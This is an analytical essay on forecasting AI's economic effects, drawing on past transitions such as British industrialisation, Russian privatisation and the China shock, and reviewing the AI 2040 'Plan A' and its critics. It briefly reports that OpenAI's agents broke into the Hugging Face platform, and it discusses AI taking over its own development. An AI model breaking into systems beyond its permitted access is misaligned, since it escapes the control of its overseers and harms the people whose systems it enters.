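In one survey, the same people forecast both AI's abilities and its effects, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the 421 forecasters, who were mostly junior AI professionals recruited through social media and a newsletter. They were not a typical group, since half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

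| Measure, at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
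| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Correcting the revenue error by expecting larger effects everywhere would have made the error on public concern worse.

AI companies' revenue also beat other forecasts. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or total employment by now, though current employment data are less reassuring for some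 groups of workers.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American workers had jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to rate 702 occupations. Ten years later, more Americans had jobs than in 2013, and unemployment was lower.

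Frey and Osborne estimated what technology could do and said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear, but many readers took their 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. The figure also depended on treating each occupation as a single unit. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) instead looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing, which vary a great deal within an occupation, and put the American figure at 9%.

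In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years (quoted in Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent*). His prediction came true early on some narrow tests. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

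Hospitals nevertheless wanted more radiologists. American programmes offered 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, up 4% in a year, and average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Mousa's explanation is partly that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital. The tests also leave out much of the job, since radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images and much of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administration.

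Demand for radiology trainees was still growing in 2026. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a record 1,478 training positions across all imaging programmes, although fewer people applied. The trade publication AuntMinnie (2026) reports a 2% rise in the main diagnostic intake, which starts in the second year after medical school.

These figures show that Hinton's advice was wrong for the decade after he gave it. They are weaker evidence about the next decade, because a hospital that takes on a trainee today is guessing how many radiologists it will need in about five years. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

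### Why a predictable trend can have unpredictable effects

Radiology shows why forecasting AI's effects takes more than knowing its abilities. Mousa describes radiologists as spending 36% of their time reading images. If AI took over all of that work, a hospital with the same number of patients would need 64% as many radiologists. But if faster, cheaper scans led doctors to order 56% more of them, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before. A forecast of employment in radiology therefore depends on how many scans doctors will order, which no AI benchmark measures.

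Smooth progress can also produce sudden effects when a job needs many steps to go right. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, which makes it useless to most employers. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. An employer might ignore AI for this task for years and then adopt it within months. Someone tracking the success rate per step could see the change coming, but would still have to guess what success rate the employer will accept and who will be liable for failures.

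People who understand a technology well can still misjudge how far it will spread. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* quotes an optimistic 1991 paper on hypertext, the linked text that became the basis of the web. Its author argued that a small community of knowledge workers would be enough to make hypertext useful, but that it would take "a long time" to reach as many people as the telephone or television, and might never do so.

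### The order in which changes arrive

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that people planning for AI should pay more attention to the order of its effects. Early changes affect who has power, what tools exist and how much the public cares about AI, which affects what will work later. It illustrates this with three possible paths.

| Path | What happens first | What is worth doing now |
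|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough makes it improve itself very quickly | Prepare to automate safety research, and to slow down together at the critical point |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up growth and research across many industries, and many people lose their jobs | Write legal rules for AI agents, and plan for governments that cannot keep up with private groups |
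| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Make these tools trustworthy, and prepare ambitious forms of cooperation that they could make possible |

A government that expected the silent path could reasonably leave unemployment for later, when far more capable AI could help with it. On the turbocharged path that would be a serious mistake, because people would lose their jobs and new billionaires would emerge before the most powerful AI arrived, and the billionaires would have more influence over what happened next. Two forecasters could agree exactly on when AI will match human researchers and still disagree about which policies to start with.

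Forethought thinks many people give the silent path too much weight. Technologies seldom improve in one huge jump, so weaker AI will probably change a good deal first. The revenue figures fit that view, though the lack of large effects on GDP fits the silent path. Forethought gives no probabilities for the three paths and accepts that several changes will probably overlap. It also suggests that people can influence the order of these changes, for example by investing early in AI that helps groups coordinate.

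Choosing between such policies calls for conditional forecasts, such as how likely mass unemployment is with and without a tax on AI companies. Popper's argument does not rule out these forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues recommend them. AI may soon supply them cheaply. The blogger Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are difficult to score because, if a government brings in the tax, nobody can check the forecast of what would have happened without it.

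## Who gained in earlier rapid transitions

Nobody can rerun a transition under a different policy, so past transitions are the closest thing to a test of who gains with and without a plan. Britain industrialised without an overall plan. The communist countries that turned to markets had reform programmes, some far more detailed than others. When the United States opened its markets to China, it already had a scheme to compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports.

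### The British Industrial Revolution

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. These figures come from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%.

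Allen attributes the lag to a shortage of capital. The new technology needed mills, machines, railways and cities, and extra workers were a poor substitute for them, so owners of capital could take a larger share of income. They saved and invested part of their profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for the new technology. From then on, wages rose with productivity. Population growth also contributed to the lag, because each new worker needed equipment. When Allen runs the model without population growth, the lag almost disappears.

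National averages hide what happened to particular trades. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how machines cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from over 50,000 hours to about 300 by 1795. The cheap yarn needed weaving, so handloom weavers prospered and thousands of people took up the trade. Then their pay fell from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Most stayed in the trade because they valued their independence and there was little other work nearby.

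Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse largely to the power loom, but overcrowding in the trade probably did much of the damage before the machines arrived in large numbers. The number of handloom weavers in Britain grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, when there were only about 14,000 power looms.

They also treat the earlier mechanisation of spinning as fairly painless, because weaving took in the displaced spinners. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* disagrees. Around 1770, hand-spinning employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, and nearly all of them were women. The textile factories of 1851 employed less than 1% of the population, and over half of those workers were men and boys. When a royal commission surveyed parishes in the 1830s, 34% of the 1,563 that replied had little or irregular work for women, and 14% had none. Many of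 the new jobs were in other places and went to other people, and wage series based mostly on men's earnings would not show the loss.

Nobody planned industrialisation, but Parliament affected who gained from it. It enforced patents and banned workers from bargaining together, while employers informally agreed not to hire each other's workers. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee in 1780 that the patent machines were "generally in the Hands of the Rich", and a pamphlet that year proposed taxing the machines. Karl Polanyi's claim that governments made the free market fits this record well.

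Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons why workers did better after about 1850. Railways, heavy industry and modern manufacturing created new tasks for people in design, repair and clerical work, instead of only automating old ones. Workers also gained the vote and the right to form unions, which helped them claim a share of the gains.

The dates fit the first reason better. Real wages were already rising in the 1840s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions did not gain full legal status until 1871. Votes and unions may have kept wages rising and certainly helped shorten hours, but they came too late to have started the rise. Allen's model reproduces the turning point without including votes or unions, although it matches the division of income less well after 1860.

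### The dispute over British wages

Economic historians disagree about how large the lag was, and the wage estimates differ far more than the output estimates.

| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen gives it | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrects it | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, using Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
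| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) collects these figures. Clark's estimate shows no lag. In *Unreal wages?* (2019), Humphries and Weisdorf object to inferring annual incomes from daily wages because nobody knows how many days people worked. They instead use payments to workers hired by the year, and find that the daily-wage method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

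Crafts accepts Allen's low wage estimates but reaches a different conclusion about how income was divided. Living standards depend on the price of what workers buy, such as bread and housing, while the labour share depends on the price of what they produce, and manufactured exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper. After adjusting for this, Crafts finds that the labour share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

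Foreign customers gained too. A given quantity of British exports bought 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. British workers were producing far more cloth, and much of the benefit went to people abroad who bought it cheaply.

Crafts had better data on national output than Allen did, so the claim that British capitalists gained at workers' expense now looks doubtful for the country as a whole. There is stronger evidence that living standards grew slowly, though they probably lagged output by less than the figures of 46% growth in output per worker and 12% in real wages suggest. The collapse in weavers' pay is not in dispute.

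### Privatisation after communism

In the 1990s, Russia's government followed a plan that moved much of an industrial economy into private hands within about three years. From late 1992 it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state firms. It also let managers and workers choose how their own firm would be privatised. Most chose an option that let them buy 51% of the shares at prices based on old book values, in a year when consumer prices rose about 26-fold. By mid-1994 managers and workers held most of the shares in the typical privatised firm, and managers usually had control.

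Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised the government, defended this concession in *Privatizing Russia* (1995). They argued that managers already controlled the firms in practice and would have blocked any scheme that left them out. The concession may well have been unavoidable, but it meant that a plan presented as giving the economy to the people confirmed the control insiders already had.

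The next stage of privatisation was worse. In late 1995 the Russian government borrowed money from a few banks and put up its shares in some of the country's most valuable firms as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks sold the shares, mostly to themselves or their associates. Oneksimbank organised the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a giant mining company, and won it with a bid of $170.1 million, $100,000 above the starting price. The organisers had disqualified a rival bid of $355 million.

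The political scientist Daniel Treisman later argued that people exaggerate the importance of these auctions, because they covered only a small part of the economy and several of the firms performed well under their new owners. That is a fair point about efficiency, but it does not change who received the assets or how little the public got for them.

Poland moved just as fast on prices but much more slowly on ownership. In January 1990 its government freed most prices, opened the country to imports and cut subsidies, so state firms had to compete before anyone bought them. Privatising the large firms took many years, partly because workers' councils had a say. Poland's mass privatisation programme in the mid-1990s covered only 512 companies. New private businesses provided much of the growth.

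China kept its central plan and let a market grow alongside it. Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tonnes at the plan price of $50 a tonne, but can sell anything beyond that at the market price of $80. Existing customers keep their cheap steel, and the mill profits from every extra tonne it can make for less than $80. The economists Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland called this "reform without losers". But it also let people with connections profit from the gap between the two prices. In this example, an official who diverted the 100 cheap tonnes to the market could pocket $3,000. Anger at this profiteering contributed to the protests of 1989. Many workers did lose out later, when state firms laid off tens of millions in the late 1990s.

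| Country | National output | Income share of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Fell by about 40% from 1990 to 1998 | Under 25% in 1990–91, over 45% in 1996 |
| Poland | Fell by nearly a fifth in two years, back to its 1989 level by about 1996 | 23% in 1989, 35% in 2015 |
| China | Grew by about 10% a year in the 1990s | 27% in 1978, 41% in 2015 |

Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and their co-authors estimated the income shares. Inequality rose in all three countries, but Russia's increase took about five years. Male life expectancy in Russia fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, though researchers disagree about how much privatisation contributed to this.

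These comparisons can't isolate the effect of policy. Poland also had private farms, creditors who forgave some of its debt, and the prospect of joining the European Union. Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued that China grew because most of its people were still peasants who could move into better jobs, not because its reforms were gradual. Ukraine privatised later than Russia and also ended up with oligarchs, so slowness alone did not prevent that outcome.

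In *Winners Take All* (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman compared post-communist countries and found that the main threat to reform often came from people who had profited from its first steps, such as bankers and managers who could buy at state prices and sell at market ones. They wanted to stop reform halfway to keep this advantage. If planners leave correcting the distribution of gains until later, the early winners may by then be strong enough to prevent it.

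### The China shock

China's manufacturing exports began to climb in 1992 and rose sharply after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Congress had helped by granting China permanent normal trade relations in 2000. The shock to American industry levelled off around 2010. Most economists had expected little harm because they thought displaced workers would move to other industries or towns.

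Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared local labour markets that had specialised in the industries China entered, such as furniture and textiles, with others that had not. They estimate that competition from China cut the share of American adults working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, or 55% of the total fall. Income per head in the most exposed areas was still lower in 2019, nearly a decade after the shock peaked.

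Consumers gained from lower prices, as did firms that used Chinese parts. But Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of the research, reports that 6.3% of Americans lost real income even after counting the cheaper goods. The national totals are less certain than the local differences, because the method measures only how much worse exposed places did than others. Estimating a national total requires further assumptions about what happened in the comparison places.

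*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which used later data that follow individual workers, found that after 2010 the exposed areas more than regained the number of jobs they had lost. Most of the new jobs were in lower-paying services such as shops, restaurants and schools, and they went largely to young people starting work and to immigrants. People who had worked in the factories in 2000 were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to leave employment or end up in worse-paid work. They also became less likely to move away, although economists had assumed the opposite.

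Judged only by total employment in 2019, these towns had recovered. Britain's hand-spinners are a similar case. Other people found work in the cotton industry, but there was none in many of the spinners' own villages.

The same imports did less harm in some other countries. Germany greatly increased its own exports to China, which limited its losses, and some Japanese regions gained jobs because their firms could buy cheaper Chinese parts. These outcomes depended mostly on what each country's industries already made, and no government had planned them as protection against the shock.

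### What Trade Adjustment Assistance achieved

The United States did have a kind of adaptive plan for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, almost 40 years before China joined the World Trade Organization. A group of laid-off workers could petition the Department of Labor, and if officials agreed that trade had caused the layoffs, the workers could get retraining and extended income support.

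Trade Adjustment Assistance was far too small for the shock from Chinese imports. In their 2013 study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government transfers in an area by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents of that, while disability insurance, which wasn't designed to help workers displaced by trade, accounted for more than $8.

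Evaluations of the programme disagree about whether it helped the people it reached. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers over four years. Participants earned less while they were training and had not caught up by the end of the four years. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) found a more favourable result using a better comparison and a longer follow-up. Some government investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so whether similar workers got help depended on who handled their case. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who did not. By then their annual earnings advantage had disappeared, which suggests that their new skills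 had lost their value.

A smaller part of the programme, wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over, worked sooner. If they took a new job at lower pay, it covered up to half the difference between their old and new wages. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work faster and earned more over the following years, and that the insurance roughly paid for itself. Even so, Congress did not renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, which stopped taking new groups of workers in July 2022.

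### How far the comparison with AI holds

Losses from AI also seem likely to be concentrated. An AI model that does bookkeeping well would benefit everyone who needs accounts but badly hurt bookkeepers. The losses may be less concentrated by place, since every town has bookkeepers. That would spare some regions the collapse that furniture towns suffered, but it could also make the people who lose out harder to see and to organise.

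Late compensation could be a bigger problem with AI than it was with trade. Trade Adjustment Assistance required evidence that imports had caused a layoff. If a firm uses AI to avoid hiring new graduates, it lays nobody off, so no laid-off workers can petition for help. Retraining may also take too long to benefit workers. The workers in Hyman's study needed years to make up the income they lost while training, and AI might be able to do their new jobs before then.

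Early ownership also matters. Richard Arkwright made a fortune from spinning machinery while Samuel Crompton, who invented a better machine, died poor, because profits went to those who won market share and could defend their rights. Makrehchi compares the political tension over factory ownership to today's tension over control of compute, data and platforms. Russia's privatisation is a looser comparison, because private companies already own the leading AI models and there is no state industry to give away. It still applies where governments hand out something valuable, such as licences, defence contracts, public data, or land and power for data centres. If only a few companies qualify when officials write the rules, those companies will probably get most of what is handed out.

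The analogy with earlier transitions is weakest on how much work machines can do. British workers eventually prospered because there was other work that machines could not do, and Americans who lost factory jobs could at least work in shops. The economist David Ricardo, who changed his mind about machinery after watching what happened to the weavers, wrote in 1821 that if machines could do all the work labour then did, "there would be no demand for labor", though no machine of his time came close to that. If AI can also do most of the new tasks that it creates, the main way wages rise in Acemoglu and Johnson's account no longer works. Neither does Allen's, because more capital raises wages only while production still needs people.

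Optimists reply that the Industrial Revolution eventually made almost everyone far richer. Mokyr (2021) calls it the beginning of a world in which ordinary people live better than the richest once did. Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, argues that competition forced firms with new machines to cut their prices, so capitalists kept no lasting surplus. Atkinson relies partly on Crafts, but Crafts also finds that the share of profits nearly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with competition passing on all the gains.

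The long-run improvement is real, and few of the pessimists deny it, but it came too late for the weavers. Mokyr and his co-authors acknowledged in 2015 that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to reflect the higher productivity.

Crafts offers a better reason for hope. British wages grew slowly largely because productivity did, at a little under 0.4% a year before 1830. The population was also growing fast enough to have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. If AI raises output much faster than steam did, there will be far more to share, and compensating the losers would take a smaller part of the gains.

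Whether governments would share the gains is a separate question. O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, points out that Britain had no universal suffrage, legal unions or modern welfare state at the time, so there is little reason to expect its wage history to repeat. Today's workers do start with more protection, but such protections have not always been enough. Russians could all vote in 1995, when the banks took over Norilsk Nickel, and Americans had both the vote and a programme for displaced workers when the furniture factories closed.

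## The AI 2040 plan and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled *Plan A*, is far more ambitious than Trade Adjustment Assistance. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that does everything better, faster and more cheaply than the best people) from 2030 to 2040. They also share some of the wealth AI produces in the meantime. It is the most detailed attempt so far to write a plan for a fast AI transition.

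### A plan written as a story

*AI 2040* uses the year-by-year format of *AI 2027* but makes a recommendation instead of a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, explained the method to the legal publication Lawfare in August. The writers choose a policy, suppose that a government adopts it, and work out what everyone would do next. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny" and says that many ambitious plans fail when examined this way.

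The method is good for finding conflicts between parts of a plan. For example, a deal that slows AI research but lets companies keep buying chips would make any later race faster, because the racers would have more compute. Plan A therefore includes a way to destroy the new chips if the deal fails.

Scenario writing is much worse at showing whether a plan would happen than whether it would hold together. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other countries act in their own interests. The story therefore assumes a president who wants the plan, and can test only whether the plan would then hold together.

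The writers also choose every side's moves. Kokotajlo thinks war games are a harder test because someone is assigned to break the plan. In a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. His colleagues dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know an attack was coming. Japan then lost the real battle in much the same way.

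Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of Plan A, calls its approach "selective optimism". According to the blogger Zvi's summary in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ngo complains that readers can't easily tell which events the group expects and which it only hopes for. Wise government decisions in the story are evidence for the plan only if they happen because the plan gives governments good information, rather than because the writers wanted a happy ending. The group has published a supplement that separates its expectations from its hopes, and admits that it wishes it had done better.

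### Five choices for a president

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner chooses one of five plans in 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible | None |
| C | Slows down a little for safety, but stays ahead of China | A few months |
| B | Does the same, and also holds China back through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | Somewhat longer |
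| A | Makes a deal with China to continue slowly under shared rules | About ten years |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut down advanced AI development | Indefinite |

The group has some sympathy for Plan S but thinks countries would be reluctant to join and the agreement would not last. It doesn't think Plan A is likely either. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July interview with Kokotajlo, gives the group's odds of something like Plan A happening as 5–20%. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

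### How Plan A would work

In the story, China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They also track down existing chips. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, according to the group's *AI 2040 transparency plan*. After that, it continues under rules that each country enforces on its own companies. Other countries join later.

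Under the plan, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal breaks down, either side can then destroy the other's new data centres without a war. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Monitoring is meant to remove the need for the two countries to trust each other. Inspectors from both would check where the chips are and whether companies are using them to train new models or only to serve customers. According to Alexander, the group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

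*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives the plan some independent support. It concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it is much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the group's own assessment, much of the core work has not started or is behind schedule, yet the story reaches worldwide enforcement in about three years.

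**Public research** means that companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Outside scientists could then look for unsafe methods, or for signs that a company had trained a chatbot to promote the company's political views. Rivals could also copy the best methods, and Kokotajlo expects many companies in several countries to end up selling roughly equivalent AI. Competition would then pass the gains to customers, as in the bookkeeping example.

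**Caps** limit how capable AI becomes and how fast the economy grows. The two countries raise the limit on AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts in nearly every field and costs far less. In the story, the economy grows about 85% a year by 2032–33, up from 3% or 4% today. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting compute and robots and selling permits for them.

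The permits largely determine who gets the money. Suppose a robot does work worth $60,000 a year and costs $20,000 a year to own and run (the numbers are invented). Without a cap, companies would keep adding robots until competition pushed the price of that work down towards $20,000, and customers would gain. With a cap, the work would stay scarce and each robot would earn $40,000 a year more than it costs. Companies would bid almost that much for a permit, so nearly all of that surplus would go to the government. Windfall Trust, in *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, reports that the plan's permit system captures a large share of the surplus from AI.

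**The citizens' dividend** pays most of the permit money to American adults. It needs to be large, because only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. The trading platform Webull quotes the plan's figures as $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Alexander gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, so the amounts are clearly imprecise. The payments also rise faster than the economy. Webull's figures increase 22-fold from 2032 to 2035, while an economy that doubles every year grows eightfold, so the government would have to collect nearly three times as large a share of output by 2035.

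Adults outside the United States and China would receive an average of $1,200 a year from the American government. Even the first dividend for Americans would be more than 37 times as large. Alexander describes including other countries in the deal as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since they cannot do much with AI on their own. So although the plan is meant to spread the gains widely, a person's share depends heavily on whether their government controls the chips.

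During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. If they don't solve it, the pause can continue past 2040. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. Friedman cites another of the group's estimates, a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with Kokotajlo's 18% chance that governments adopt the deal, that gives roughly a 9% chance that it is adopted and still working properly a decade later.

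### Krier's objections and the reply

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made nine objections to Plan A. The AI Futures Project quotes and answers them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). Three of the objections matter most for whether anyone can plan a fast transition.

Krier first objects that Plan A is a blueprint. He thinks a government strategy should keep options open, and that a step-by-step guide for something as broad as AI and the economy resembles the worst kinds of central planning. Like Lindblom, he prefers muddling through, except for a few risks such as biological weapons. He also argues that people learn about AI by building it, and that if they had paused at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they would understand AI much less well today.

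The group replies that muddling through takes time, and that the other plans allow at most a few months for it before AI takes over its own development. Plan A adds ten years in which companies can try safety methods and governments can try different rules. It also pauses only once AI has reached expert level, so the comparison with GPT-2 does not hold.

That answer is good for the 2030s but weak for 2029. Governments could adjust most of the later rules as they learned, but they would first have to take control of the chip supply, make companies publish their research and begin building data centres within a rival's reach. Plan A is closer to a fixed plan for entering the deal, followed by an adaptive plan for living under it. One reader of the exchange similarly argued that forced transparency might give policymakers more room to experiment but is itself a very big change to make at the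 start.

Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he may regret writing a story in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first. That would give officials a chance to find out which rules work before they build a treaty on them.

Krier also argues that Plan A gives governments too much power. He points out that states have been responsible for more of history's horrors than companies have, and says the monitoring would catch countries that cheat on the deal but not officials who abuse it. The group answers that an American president can already commandeer an AI company or block its exports, and that publishing the research would let the public see what officials were doing. A reader objected that using those powers uses up a lot of political capital, and that the courts might stop the president.

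Ten extra years don't help much with abuses of power, because journalists and courts would have longer to notice them but officials would also have longer to commit them. Officials might also have a financial motive to keep the cap tight, since a government that pays its citizens out of permit fees could lose money by loosening it, even when that would make goods cheaper. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, conceded in the comments that Plan A involves governments more than at present, and that this is a real downside for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

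Privacy is part of the same dispute. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn examines how much computing would come with a guarantee that nobody records what customers ask. The plan allows the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a full guarantee and 100 billion with none. If both limits were reached, fully private computing would be about a millionth of the rest. If most businesses and political campaigns ran on AI, a government that broke its promises could watch almost everything.

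Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, and that Plan A would still work with far more private computing. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander defends the chip controls and recalls a Washington insider's complaint that people in technology think enforcing ordinary regulation would require a world dictatorship. This is a fair defence of tracking chips, but 1a3orn worries mostly about monitoring what people do with them.

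Krier's third objection is that the plan's economics depend on several disputed assumptions all being right. AI has to spread very quickly, robots have to become reliable and legal almost everywhere, companies have to reorganise around them, and the robots then have to build more robots. If four such assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, the chance of all four being right would be 24%. Krier doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032, and the plan's figure for 2033 is much higher.

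The group says it has defended fast growth at length and that Krier does not engage with the argument. The assumptions are also not fully independent, since AI good enough to run a robot factory would probably help with the other steps. The promised ten years of experiments partly answer the objection, because governments could measure growth and adjust the caps. If growth were slow, companies might need few permits and the dividend would be small. But companies would still have given up their trade secrets and governments would still be running the inspections, so the plan would have imposed heavy burdens to guard against something that did not happen.

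Several readers thought the group's reply to Krier was ineffective. One counted 16 quotations that the group had listed as false representations by Krier and found that some were ordinary disagreements about what the policies would do. Another said the reply's angry tone made Krier look better. That reader was also unimpressed by the group's insistence that not all profits would go to AI companies, because the group expects most of the rest to go to Nvidia and a handful of other firms.

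In a more technical exchange, a reader challenged the group's claim that published code and training data would let users check a model better than having the finished model itself. The reader thought the finished model would be more useful today. Larsen acknowledged that the passage was somewhat misleading, because most of the training data would stay in a closed database that only AIs could fully check.

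### Would the deal hold?

Krier's critique is mostly about whether governments should want Plan A. 1a3orn doubts that Plan A is a deal, because it has detailed arrangements for the US and China to destroy each other's data centres but almost none for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China gives in. 1a3orn asks why either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without better rules for settling disputes.

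Kokotajlo replies that even this would be better than the present situation, and that the group would welcome a better procedure. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview, he prefers a looser comparison with the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted and spied on each other but their officials stayed in constant contact and planned the war together. The comparison works only if both governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy, as the Allies saw Germany.

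1a3orn is not sure that China will sign the agreement. The United States may be about eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity generation. Its leaders might reasonably think they can catch up without signing one of the most intrusive agreements in history. Kokotajlo accepts that a good chance of catching up would weaken China's reasons to sign, but says it would strengthen America's.

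Friedman argues that the plan mistakenly treats monitoring as if it created commitment. Inspectors can report that a country has broken the rules, but they cannot give it a reason to keep complying when its leaders or relative power change. Access to American research and time to catch up would attract China to the deal, but Washington would least want to give these away. A president also cannot put the deal into effect alone, because Congress controls the money, private companies own the data centres and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

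Friedman would start with much smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few dangerous abilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Each side could reverse its concessions. This approach fits well with Kokotajlo's second thoughts about starting at home. It may be too slow if superintelligence is four years away, but the same measures would help prepare for a larger deal.

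A late collapse of the deal could be worse than never making it. Companies would have spent years accumulating chips, which Tom Davidson of Forethought compares to dry tinder. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. A dangerous final stretch that would have taken a year in 2030 could then take five weeks.

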